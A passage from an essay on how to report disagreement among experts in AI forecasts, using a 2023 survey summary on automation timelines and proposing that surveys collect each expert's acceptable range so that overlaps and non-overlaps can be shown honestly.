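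Showing the range is reasonable, because it can be a fair summary of what the field as a whole knows, and a reader who concludes that nobody can narrow it further has learned something correct. But that doesn't justify hiding that the range comes from disagreement. Whether experts disagree affects decisions as well as trust. In the earlier example of an official choosing a precaution, research that settled a dispute between two experts was worth about three times as much as research that narrowed a range they shared. An official who mistakes a dispute for shared uncertainty may spend too little on finding out who is right. Readers may also discover the disagreement anyway, because the experts post their own numbers online.

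Writers can easily hide experts' disagreement without meaning to. In his full summary of the 2023 survey, Adamczewski carefully reports that the median expert gives a 20% chance of full automation by 2048 and 80% by 2103, and that the middle half of experts' probabilities for 2048 run from 1% to 60%. For readers who need something simpler, he suggests giving 2048 to 2103 as the period in which experts think full automation is most likely to become possible. This shorter version leaves out the disagreement, and at least a quarter of the experts would reject it, since they gave a 60% chance or more of automation before the period begins.

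A survey can get honest ranges by asking each expert for one. Suppose the expert who said 1% would accept anything from 0.5% to 8%, and the one who said 30% would accept anything from 5% to 50%. A journalist could then report both ranges and add that they overlap between 5% and 8%. Benjamin and Budescu's participants rated overlapping ranges about as favourably as a single shared one, so reporting the overlap might preserve some trust without misquoting anyone, though nobody has tried it with AI forecasts. The survey would have to let experts with firm views give a single figure. If LeCun and Yampolskiy both did so, readers should be able to see that their answers don't overlap.
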